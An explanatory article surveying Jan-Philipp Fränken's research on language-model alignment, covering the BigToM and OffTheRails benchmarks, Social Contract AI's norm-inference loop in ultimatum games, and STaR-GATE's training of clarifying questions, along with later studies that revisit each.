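# Jan-Philipp Fränken's work on aligning language models with group norms, user preferences and written principles

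## Career, basic concepts and tests of social and moral reasoning

Jan-Philipp Fränken trained as a psychologist and works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. He did most of his published work on alignment, the problem of getting such models to act as people want, as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University in 2023 and 2024. There he and his colleagues built Social Contract AI, STaR-GATE and SAMI. Social Contract AI infers a group's norms from its behaviour, STaR-GATE trains a model to ask users what they want, and SAMI trains a model to follow written principles without anyone marking which answers are better. They also wrote tests of whether models can reason about people's minds and about moral dilemmas. Since January 2025 he has worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind.

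### Career

According to the CV on his website, Fränken earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Maastricht University (2015 to 2018) and a master's in cognitive science at University College London (2019), then completed a PhD in psychology at the University of Edinburgh in December 2022. The bibliography database CSAuthors lists three papers from his Edinburgh years, all on how people learn from one another. One (2020) examines whether people revise their beliefs differently when the opinions they hear depend on each other. Another (2021) uses a simulation to argue that cascades of opinion across a network are enough to produce echo chambers.

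From September 2022 to January 2023 he was a visiting researcher with Steven Piantadosi at the University of California, Berkeley. He was then a postdoc at Stanford from March 2023 to November 2024, advised by Noah Goodman and Tobias Gerstenberg. He now works in post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. He also coauthored *Generative Reward Models* (2024), a paper on "Meta Chain-of-Thought" reasoning (2025) and the Gemini 2.5 report (2025).

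Fränken's homepage describes his job and background but gives no opinions about alignment. His views on the subject are known from coauthored papers, and the claims in those papers are the group's.

### How developers train and score language models

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since ordinary text contains both. Further training, usually on human-written examples or ratings, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests. The ratings are often preference labels, records of which of two answers a person judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those labels and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Preference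 labels are expensive to collect and don't include the reasons for people's judgments.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write down some of the reasons for preferring one answer to another in a constitution, a short set of principles in plain language. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewrites. A model then picks the better of two answers according to the principles, and its picks replace human preference labels about harmful content.

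Fränken's papers often use two measurements, log probability and win rate. The log probability of a text is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities .5, .2 and .1, the text has probability .01 and a log probability of about −4.6. Values closer to zero mean that the text is more likely under the model. Researchers can use log probabilities to test a model on multiple-choice questions even if it has never learned to follow instructions. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) computed the log probability of every answer option for 48 models, averaged it over tokens to avoid penalizing long options, and took the option with the highest average as the model's choice. Fine-tuned models did better than base models. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers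 one model's answer to another's, with 50% as parity. The judge in these papers is usually GPT-4, which is cheap and consistent, but the win rate then measures GPT-4's preferences, and model judges have known biases, for instance towards longer answers.

### BigToM, a test of reasoning about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. By early 2023, some researchers had given GPT-3 and GPT-4 stories like this and concluded that theory of mind had emerged in them, while others had found that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail.

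In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), joint first authors Kanishk Gandhi and Fränken and their colleagues argued that existing tests were flawed. The expert-written sets were small and resembled famous stories that might have been in the models' training data, while the large crowd-sourced set had ambiguous answers. Few tests had the control conditions needed to show where a model goes wrong. The team designed its own benchmark, BigToM, to be large and include such controls.

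They built it in three stages, starting with a causal template, a diagram of the causes and effects in this kind of story. In the template, a person in some setting has a desire and forms a belief from what she perceives. An event then changes the world, and whether she notices it determines what she believes and does next. In the second stage, GPT-4 filled in the template from three worked examples, writing one sentence for each variable. Finally, the researchers assembled test items by choosing which sentences to include.

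Holding back parts of a filled-in template lets it yield many closely matched items. Each of the three kinds of question comes in versions where the person does or does not notice the event, where her initial belief is stated or left out, and where the event is the real one or an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play. That makes 24 conditions. A 25th only checks whether a model can tell what the person believes at the start. With 200 templates, the total is 5,000 items.

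In the paper's running example, a barista named Noor wants to make the oat milk cappuccino a customer ordered, so she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk.

- **Forward belief.** The story states whether Noor saw the swap and the question is what she believes is in the pitcher. If she saw it, the answer is almond milk (the true-belief version). If she did not, it is oat milk (the false-belief version).
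- **Forward action.** The story again states what she saw, but the question is what she will do. A Noor who saw the swap would have to fetch more oat milk; a Noor who missed it would go on with the pitcher she has. The model has to supply the belief in between.
- **Backward belief.** The story leaves out whether she saw the swap and reports her action instead. If she goes ahead and uses the pitcher for the customer's drink, she presumably takes the milk to be oat.

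Gandhi and colleagues give these inferences as probabilities in a shortened form. Written out in full, forward action is

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept),

with the sum running over the beliefs Noor might hold. Backward belief runs the other way:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × Σ P(belief | percept) × P(percept),

with the sum running over what she might have seen. The last factor is the awkward one. Nothing in the story gives the chance that Noor was looking when the coworker made the swap, so a reader has to lean on the action, and some actions are more telling than others.

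People also find backward belief inference hard. The 20 participants in the human baseline were 82% accurate in the true-belief version and 72% accurate in the false-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to unavoidable uncertainty about what the character had noticed.

For models they used a stricter score, which counts a false-belief answer only if the model also got the matching true-belief item right. Otherwise, a model that overlooked the swap and always answered "oat milk" would get a perfect false-belief score. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored .97 on forward belief when the story left out the initial belief and .90 when the story included it. It scored .79 and .90, respectively, on forward action, and .40 on backward belief in both cases. The other models did much worse, and on backward belief they were mostly far below chance, often because they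 gave the belief stated at the start of the story.

With the initial belief stated, GPT-4 scored 62% on true belief, below the human 82%, and 77% on false belief, slightly above the human 72%. Its joint score of .40 is lower because it requires getting both versions right. Even if people's correct answers to the two versions overlapped as little as possible, they would have got both right 54% of the time, still more often than GPT-4.

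#### The circularity objection

GPT-4 wrote the sentences and also got the best score, so the test may have favored it. Gandhi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that writing a template requires knowing only the immediate causal steps, whereas answering a test item requires inferring some of those steps when they are hidden. GPT-4's imperfect score on its own material suggests that these are different abilities. The researchers also had Claude-2, an Anthropic model, generate a second set of items. GPT-4 scored about as well on those as on its own, and better than Claude-2 did.

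This reply is convincing for backward belief. It is less convincing for forward action, because the generation prompt explicitly requires GPT-4 to write what the character would do in either case, which is nearly the test question. For forward action, the reply therefore has to depend mostly on the Claude-2 check.

Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Two authors inspected 100 templates in all 25 conditions and rated them highly, and 200 online participants rated the items clearer and less ambiguous than crowd-sourced ones and at least as good as expert-written ones. But the participants saw only forward-belief items, and one of the backward-belief items printed in the paper has a questionable answer. In it, wind blows away Azola's parcel, which holds a book, and a neighbour puts a parcel holding a scarf in its place. Azola then retrieves the original parcel. The question is whether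 she believes "the package" contains the book or the scarf. The official answer is the scarf, though the parcel she retrieved holds the book.

#### What later studies found

The 2023 scores are now out of date, and newer work has changed how to read them. Forward questions have become easy. *AutoToM* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 96% on forward true-belief questions and 88.5% on forward false-belief ones. In *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, Hu and Zhu (2026) found that three small models, with fewer than four billion parameters, were already at ceiling. Backward-belief questions stayed difficult for much longer, as the accuracies below show (in per cent; guessing gives 50).

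| Who answered the backward-belief questions | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | 82 | 72 |
| GPT-4, initial belief stated (2023) | 62 | 77 |
| GPT-4, initial belief left out (2023) | 86 | 53 |
| GPT-4o (*AutoToM*) | 63.5 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (*AutoToM*) | 70 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o with the AutoToM method | 73 | 78.5 |
| Three small models, range (Hu and Zhu) | 57.5–86 | 40–46.5 |

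The rows are not perfectly matched. People saw the version that states the initial belief, while the worked example in *AutoToM* leaves it out.

AutoToM has a language model estimate each term of a formula like the backward one above, then applies Bayes' rule to them. In one BigToM story, a monkey damages a florist's roses, and she goes on arranging the bouquet. The estimated probability that she believes the roses are fresh is .50 when the calculation includes only the state of the world and her possible observations, and .97 when it also includes her goal and action. Hu and Zhu improved their small models without any training, by repeatedly regenerating parts of an answer and increasingly favouring versions that were probable as a whole. So part of the failure on backward belief seems to come from how researchers get answers from a model. A right answer does not guarantee good reasoning.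 Under another sampling method, one of Hu and Zhu's models reached 64.5% on false beliefs, but its explanations treated a change in the world as a change in what the character believed.

BigToM's items were also part of the problem. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some have incoherent stories or wrong official answers. The research team had 510 online participants answer a sample of 600 scenarios again and kept the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. On those, GPT-4o scored 98%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 between 98% and 99%, and DeepSeek R1 about 97%. This filter removes faulty items, but also items on which sensible people differ, probably including many backward-belief questions. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show whether models have caught up on the hard questions.

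In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) dropped 50 BigToM items because the stories lacked an event that the official answer depended on, and tested twelve models on 1,200 others. GPT-3.5, an older version of which struggled in 2023, got 86.9%, while GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, got 85.1%. Chung and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the public items in training. Whatever the reason, a test on which GPT-3.5 scores higher than a 2026 model no longer ranks models usefully.

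A high score also doesn't show how a model gets its answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) intervened on the internal workings of Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found preliminary evidence that the model tracks beliefs in BigToM stories with the same mechanism it uses on the paper's own dataset, though BigToM's stories were too irregular for the full set of experiments. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied other benchmarks of this type and found some reason to be suspicious of high scores. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on one of them rose from 41% to 79% while its answers became 88% shorter.

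### OffTheRails and moral dilemmas

The template method does not depend on beliefs as the subject. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, applied it to dilemmas of the kind philosophers discuss with runaway trolleys, where someone can bring about a good result at the price of some harm. Their benchmark, OffTheRails, varies three things that earlier psychological work had linked to moral judgement:

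- whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect;
- whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway;
- whether the person acted or failed to stop someone else.

Two options for each give eight versions of a scenario, and 50 scenarios give 400 items.

The example character, another Noor, is an architect who can renovate a park. The work temporarily deprives residents of the park as a means to better facilities. In the avoidable version, residents would have kept the park if she had done nothing. In the unavoidable version, a city construction mandate would have closed the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not prevent it.

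GPT-4 also wrote these texts, but it needed more help than it had for BigToM. It could not reliably distinguish the "means" version from the "side effect" version when asked for both together, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage. In a first experiment, 80 participants rated how bad the harms were and how good the benefits were. The main experiment used only mild harms, because the group's earlier work had found that severe harms mask the effects of everything else.

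In that experiment, 100 people judged 80 items from 10 of the scenarios, rating whether the action was permissible and whether the person had intended the harm. They rated an action less permissible when the harm was a means (a difference of .09) and when it was avoidable (.24), and in both cases they gave higher ratings for intention (.19 and .33). These effects are small. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of acting compared with failing to act, although their interval for permissibility, .02 to .15, excludes zero. This difference is in the opposite direction from their prediction, with acting rated slightly more permissible than failing to act. The researchers suggest that the second person in the omission stories may have altered people's intuitions, and that readers may have assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not.

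GPT-4 and Claude-2.1 showed the same broad pattern. They rated harms as less permissible and more intended when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable, and their ratings showed no clear difference between acting and omitting. Both models' ratings correlated positively with people's, more so for permissibility than for intention. On intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating available, which left little variation to correlate with people's ratings. The agreement has some value as evidence because the eight versions of a story differ in only a few words. But it is agreement with the average participant on 10 scenarios of mild inconvenience, such as a closed park, so it is weak evidence of how a model would judge a case where much is at stake.

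The group applied the template method again, this time to emotions, in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), with Fränken as third author. They tested 567 people and three models on 1,280 items and found that the models agreed with the majority answer about as often as individual people did, and sometimes more often. They scored the models against people's answers instead of the templates' own labels because, for one set of emotion questions, those labels matched people's choices only 41% of the time.

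## Social Contract AI: inferring a group's norms from its behaviour

In BigToM's backward questions, a model has to infer one person's beliefs from her actions. *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) attempts a similar inference for a whole group. It proposes an assistant that observes how people treat each other, infers the norm they share and then follows it.

Fränken and his colleagues were responding to two problems they saw with Constitutional AI's written principles. People who write a constitution may unintentionally build in their own preferences, and the assistant may then treat some users worse than others. It is also hard to tell how well a principle such as "do not be hateful" will hold up when a request fits more than one task or is unlike anything in the assistant's training. Their alternative has a single fixed rule, which they call the meta-principle: find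 out the group's norms or preferences and align the assistant with them.

### Virtual bargaining and inversion of agreement

The "social contract" in the name comes from psychology. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, proposed that people whose choices affect each other do what they would agree to if they could bargain openly. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, gives the example of two colleagues at a crowded conference. One sees the other arrive, points to her own name badge and then across the room, and the newcomer sets off for the registration desk. They have no time to negotiate, but each can work out what the other expects. Chater argues that people make such bargains constantly, and that a machine would have to do the same to work alongside them.

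Levine, Chater and colleagues applied this idea to morality in *Resource-rational contractualism*. In their account, people can't bargain over every case, so they use rules and rough calculations that approximate what a bargain would have produced. Fränken and colleagues drew on a 2023 version of that paper for the idea of inverting a model of agreement. What people agree on depends on their wants and circumstances, so an observer can infer both from the agreement. If every boat in a fishing village stops fishing at the same catch, a visitor can guess that fish are scarce and that the villagers care about next year's supply.

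### How the loop works

The experiments use the ultimatum game, a standard game in economics. A proposer suggests how to split a pot of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. The players are simulated users, each a separate instance of a language model with the same hidden policy, such as "be selfish when making offers".

The assistant starts with a random policy and has to learn the users' policy. One model reads the record of the games and writes a short policy. A second model plays by that policy without seeing the record or the meta-principle. The new games go into the record, and the cycle repeats for five rounds. The models' weights never change, so everything the assistant has learned is in the text of its policy. Fränken and colleagues explain in their appendix that they did not let each user talk to a separate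 copy of the model because each copy would adapt to one person, and the aim was to find norms that serve the group.

Here is how one round might go with a $10 pot and users whose hidden policy is to be altruistic.

1. In eight games between users, the proposer offers the whole $10 and the responder accepts.
2. The assistant plays two games with users. As proposer it offers $5, because GPT-4 tends to split evenly unless told otherwise. As responder it accepts $10.
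3. The policy-writing model reads all ten games and the assistant's current policy. It compares the assistant's $5 with the users' $10 and writes a new policy, perhaps "Always prioritize the well-being of others over your own", which appears in the paper's sample prompt.
4. In the next round the assistant has only that sentence to go on, and it offers $10. Its offered share, the paper's main measure, has risen from 50% to 100% and now matches the users'.

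The researchers describe this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a score for good outcomes, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse problem starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A player who keeps giving away $10 is probably not trying to get rich. The Bayesian version assigns each candidate norm a probability:

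P(norm | games) ∝ P(games | norm) × P(norm).

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the norm was before any games were played. In the algorithm that the appendix uses as a model, an agent draws one norm at random according to these probabilities, plays as well as it can under that norm, adds the results to the record and updates the probabilities.

The prompt loop follows the same steps but only approximates this. The policy-writing model never calculates a probability, and Fränken and colleagues interpret each policy it writes as a draw from the distribution. Even that interpretation is questionable, because they ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Differences between runs presumably came from the random starting policies, currencies and amounts.

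The method is also closer to using a written constitution than it first appears, because the loop produces a short text of rules, which the appendix calls a constitution. A model writes this text after observing the users, but the researchers write that model's instructions, which affect the result. For instance, they told it to keep the principle short and general, and not to be afraid to push the assistant "TO THE EXTREME". The last instruction helps when users give away everything or nothing, but it would probably mislead the model about a group that usually offers 40%.

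The method is contractual only in a loose sense. According to Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), the main contractualist theories in philosophy all require an agreement to take account of the interests of everyone it affects and to benefit all of them. Social Contract AI checks neither condition. A common formal test of mutual benefit, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. For two people who value money equally, an even split of $10 scores 5 × 5 = 25, while giving everything to one person scores 10 × 0 = 0. The selfish and altruistic norms in these experiments therefore both get the lowest possible score, but the assistant still succeeds by copying them.

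### What the simulations found

Fränken and colleagues ran 20 GPT-4 simulations in each setting, usually with eight user–user games and two assistant–user games per round. They first confirmed that the users followed their policies, with selfish users offering 0% of the pot and altruistic users offering 100%.

When all users had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after a single revision. Learning was slower when the researchers replaced the eight user–user games with games between copies of the assistant, which left much less evidence of the users' norm.

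They also tested mixed groups. With 80% selfish and 20% altruistic users, about 80% of runs ended with a selfish policy and about 20% with an altruistic one. Groups with a 50/50 or 20/80 mix showed the same pattern.

The learned policies did not transfer well. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars made selfish offers in dollars, but its offers moved towards altruism when the currency changed to grams of medicine. The researchers had arbitrarily chosen altruism as its prior. Switching from amounts under 1,000 to amounts in the billions had a similar effect. In an exploratory run where the assistant had to give reasons, it kept 40 of 48 dollars but only 11 of 33 litres of baby formula, citing the well-being of infants.

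This is awkward for the proposal, since one complaint about constitutions was that they have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. But the baby formula answer isn't obviously a mistake. Many people who would keep most of the money would share the formula, and games about dollars can't show what a group would do with it, however many are played. Without that evidence, the answer depends on the prior, which the developers chose in these experiments.

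In the last test, the users' manners clashed with their policy. One altruistic user gave away all 16 dollars and added, "You better be grateful for this generous offer, you ungrateful swine!" The assistant still moved towards altruistic offers, but more slowly, and had not fully matched the users after five rounds. Selfish users with fawning manners slowed it similarly.

### A match across runs is not a compromise

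Each run with a mixed group produces a single policy, so the group is represented proportionally only across runs. In the 80/20 group, the assistant keeps everything in about four runs out of five and gives everything away in the rest. The average offer across runs is about 20%, the same as the group's average, but an assistant with either policy would never offer that. The procedure amounts to picking a user at random and copying her, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. It is fair in the sense that every user has an equal chance of being copied, but the users have not agreed on anything.

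Twenty runs is also a small sample. If 16 of them were selfish, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The pattern is more believable because it appeared in all three mixes. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the distribution only across runs, and suggest prompting the assistant to learn several policies within one run.

Even then, the assistant would have to decide what to do with conflicting norms. Jared Moore, who cowrote Social Contract AI, later studied a version of this problem with Choi and Levine in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024). They asked people to pick the best compromise among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. Adding the savings favours the first proposal, 203 to 153.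 Multiplying them, as in the Nash solution, favours the second, 132,651 to 10,201. Where the two methods disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. Language models' judgments differed from people's in important ways, which is a reason not to let a model choose the compromise unchecked. Using the product also requires knowing how much each group would gain, which Social Contract AI doesn't estimate.

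### Behaviour is not endorsement

No people took part in the Social Contract AI experiments. A language model simulated the users at temperature 0, so users with the same policy behaved identically. Fränken and colleagues chose this setup to keep noise out of the learning problem, and said they would study noisy users later. But members of a real group apply a shared norm unevenly and make mistakes. The task was also easier because the behaviour GPT-4 had to explain came from a language model following a one-line instruction. The simulations show that GPT-4 can recover such an instruction from clean examples, but they provide little evidence about whether it could learn the norms of an office or a town.

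A larger problem would remain even with perfect data about real people. Groups often behave in ways their members don't approve of. People give in to pressure, or act selfishly because they expect everyone else to. The researchers come close to conceding this in the prompt, where they warn the model that the users' principles "might not necessarily be the most ethically just ones", then ask for an assistant that behaves exactly like the users.

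Virtual bargaining has the same difficulty. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) describes a gangster and his sidekick approaching a restaurant table. The gangster heads for the best seat and the sidekick for the worst, because both know how a negotiation between them would end. An observer could learn the seating norm from this, but not whether the sidekick thinks it is fair.

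Using behaviour can still make sense, because people follow many norms they would struggle to put into words, and users may not endorse what a developer writes for them either. Observed behaviour is useful evidence about a group's norms, but the meta-principle makes it the standard to meet.

### Later work on norms and agreements

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) fixes part of this by separating norms from desires. Its simulated agents gather apples and keep a river clean, and each assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of rules. An agent therefore treats it as evidence of a rule when others act against their own interests, for example by leaving ripe apples on someone else's land. By this logic, a proposer who keeps the whole $10 gives no evidence of a norm, because wanting money already explains the choice,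 whereas Social Contract AI would record a norm of selfishness.

A newcomer watching three experienced agents learned most of their five rules within 300 time steps, where earlier methods had needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. For example, it wrongly concluded that moving was forbidden while the river was very dirty, because the others kept the river clean and it never saw anyone move in those conditions. When a group started with no rules, its members converged on some, many of which served no purpose. Although the method can distinguish norms from desires, it can't tell whether a norm is useful.

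Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, change the target. Their group includes Noah Goodman, who was also an author of Social Contract AI. They want AI systems to follow the agreements that the affected people would endorse under fair conditions, and to treat rules as cheap stand-ins for those agreements. If a town bans noise after 10 PM but all the neighbours have consented to a New Year's Eve party, the system should see that the reason for the rule no longer applies. Formally, it should choose the way of deciding that maximizes the expected value of

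(gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N) − cost of deciding.

Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile only when it improves the outcome by more than it costs.

They tested this with prompts on 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a protected file when it can't reach the collaborator who owns it. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half the cases, while in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Prompts to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the second kind. Prompts to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both kinds but used the most computation. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between. However, the researchers wrote the answer key themselves and used simulated bargaining to decide the hard cases, so the near-perfect score partly results from how they chose the answers. Unlike Social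 Contract AI, this approach tries to identify what people would endorse, but it relies on a model's guess.

Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, doubt that any specification written in advance will be enough. They compare alignment to what economists call an incomplete contract. The rewards a developer sets for a model's behaviour cannot cover every situation, just as a legal contract cannot. Norms also change, so a model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional. Like Fränken and colleagues, they want assistants that adapt to changing norms. But they also want the affected communities to discuss what a model should aim for and to keep revising it, and they warn that the contract metaphor can hide the question of who sets the terms. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so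 it doesn't show how well such deliberation would work. Deliberation does, however, give people a chance to reject a norm they currently follow, which they would not get from an assistant that only observes them.

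## STaR-GATE and PERSONA: asking users what they want and testing on varied users

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024; the first two authors contributed equally) trains an assistant to ask users what they want, whereas Social Contract AI learns by watching people. The paper starts with a user who asks a language model for a pasta recipe. A vegetarian and a lover of Neapolitan cooking might type the same words and want different dishes. This is task ambiguity, where the same request can be a different task depending on who makes it. A model that doesn't ask will probably give both users the same generic recipe.

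Andukuri and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages models from asking questions. They cite an earlier study that linked this training to fewer follow-up questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest this happens because raters usually compare single replies. Raters may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant over a clarifying question, because they don't see how much better the next reply would have been.

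### The two parent methods

The "GATE" in STaR-GATE stands for generative active task elicitation, in which a model finds out what someone wants by interviewing them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes and then predict which articles they would read, which email addresses they thought a website should accept, and when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for people to judge. Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

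GPT-4 predicted people's decisions better after an interview than after reading a paragraph they had written in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the measure also rewarded speed. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. Interviews can help because people don't fully know their own preferences. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

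GATE only prompts a model, so its questions are only as good as the model's existing ability to ask them. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", offers a way to train that ability. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the original model on it. The improved model then wrote the next batch of reasoning. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. A six-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times larger (73.0%). STaR-GATE applies the same idea to questions, keeping those that lead to a good answer.

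Both methods descend from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves, and a slow search program, the expert, uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. The network learns to imitate the expert, which makes the next search stronger. STaR-GATE replaces the search program with the best of ten attempts by the current model. That attempt is better than the model's typical one, so learning to imitate it should make the next ten attempts better.

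### How STaR-GATE works

The training uses three language models. The Oracle, GPT-4, receives the user's persona, a short description of an invented person. The Roleplayer, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, simulates a user with that persona. The Questioner, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is the model being trained and receives only the request.

1. The Oracle reads the request and the persona and writes a "gold response", a model answer for that person.
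2. The Questioner interviews the Roleplayer ten times, asking up to three questions each time.
3. For each conversation, the researchers compute the log probability that the original Questioner assigns to the gold response. They keep the conversation with the highest value.
4. The current Questioner answers the request itself, using the kept conversation.
5. The researchers train the original model on the kept questions and this answer, but not on the Roleplayer's replies. The result is the Questioner for the next round.

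Suppose the Oracle has written a vegetarian recipe. A conversation in which the user mentions being vegetarian makes that recipe much more probable than one about wine, so it is more likely to be kept. Formally, the aim is to maximise

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[log p₀(gᵢⱼ | tᵢ, sᵢⱼ)],

where tᵢ is a task, gᵢⱼ is the gold response to it for persona j, sᵢⱼ is a conversation, and p₀ is the probability under the original model. The expectation E averages over the conversations the Questioner might have. Because p₀ stays fixed, the Questioner can't raise its score by learning to write like GPT-4. It has to get more useful information out of the user.

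What counts as useful depends on GPT-4's gold response, which can be odd. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who sails and exchanges letters with a stranger. Her gold response about preparing for a job interview compares unexpected questions to the letters and recommends a routine as calming as sailing. A conversation that brings up sailing would probably score well, although sailing has little to do with getting the job.

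The researchers took 550 requests from a public dataset and had GPT-4 write 110 personas. They made two training sets, each pairing 250 requests with 50 personas, and a test set pairing 50 requests with 10 personas, for a total of 25,500 pairs. Training alternated between the two sets so that the Questioner did not produce new conversations from the items it had just trained on.

### What the experiments found

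After two iterations, GPT-4, which saw the persona when judging, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The gold responses also became more probable with each iteration, and were much less probable when the Roleplayer answered as a different person. The questions therefore drew out facts about the individual user, beyond generally helpful context.

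Andukuri and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Variant | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72% after two iterations |
| Mistral-7B plays the user in the test | 65% after two iterations |
| Gemma-7B plays the user in the test | 62% after one iteration |
| Training on questions only | Falls over the iterations |
| Training on questions and gold responses | Falls, then returns to about 50% |
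| Original model answers, using the trained model's conversations | 57% after two iterations, 50% after three |
| Llama-3-8B in all three roles | 65% after one iteration |
| Llama-3-8B with GPT-4 as Oracle | 66% |

A model trained only on questions loses the ability to answer and keeps asking. Also training it on its own answers prevents this by keeping the way it answers close to that of the previous round. Gold responses are a poor substitute for these answers because the Oracle has read the whole persona, so they contain facts that never came up in the conversation, and a model trained on them learns to make up details about the user.

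The 57% result complicates the claim that the model wins by asking better questions. If better questions accounted for most of the gain, the original model should also have written much better answers from the new conversations. Andukuri and colleagues reply, plausibly, that the original model had never learned to use such conversations. If so, a large part of the 72% comes from learning to use what the user said.

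The Llama results suggest that the method does not need a stronger model to write the gold responses, though the researchers call this test exploratory. The Oracle still needs a full description of the user, which a developer won't usually have for real people. No people took part in the experiments. The researchers also set how many questions the model asked before answering, so it never learned when a question was worth asking.

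### Later work on clarifying questions

Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, kept most of this design but also trained on the worst conversations. They used direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two texts more probable relative to the worse one. In their rerun, STaR-GATE won 73.8% of comparisons against the original model, close to the published figure, and TO-GATE won 83.2%. Leaving out the contrast between good and bad questions lowered TO-GATE's win rate by 5.7 points, while leaving out the special treatment of final answers lowered it by 2.1, so the questions mattered more in their version. They also found that the judge was sensitive to the order of the answers, with STaR-GATE winning 82% of comparisons in one order and 66% in the other. Andukuri and colleagues had randomised the order, so this sensitivity should not have biased their result.

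Zhang and colleagues studied short factual questions that can be read in several ways, such as one about "football". They compared a log-probability score like STaR-GATE's with a check of whether the model's final answer matched the one each simulated user wanted. With Llama 2, matching led to an answer quality of 32.8 out of 100, compared with 27.2 for log-probability, and the gaps were smaller with two other models. Matching works only when there is a short correct answer, so open-ended requests, such as one for a pasta recipe, need a different score.

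They also trained a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time. Its decisions about when to answer directly were right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for random choices at the same rate of asking. Measured against people's labels of which questions were ambiguous, it scored 54%, barely better than the 52% expected by chance.

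In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) scored a student model's questions by whether it could then solve a maths or coding problem. Training raised the chance of at least one correct solution in five attempts by up to 55 percentage points in maths and 23 in coding. A stronger model answered the questions, so the student was learning to get help from a teacher rather than to find out what a user prefers.

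Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, rewarded questions that drew out information the user had not yet given. Their seven-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 18% on automatic measures. Human raters favoured its questions by 42% and its final outlines by 28%. STaR-GATE's evaluation did not include human raters.

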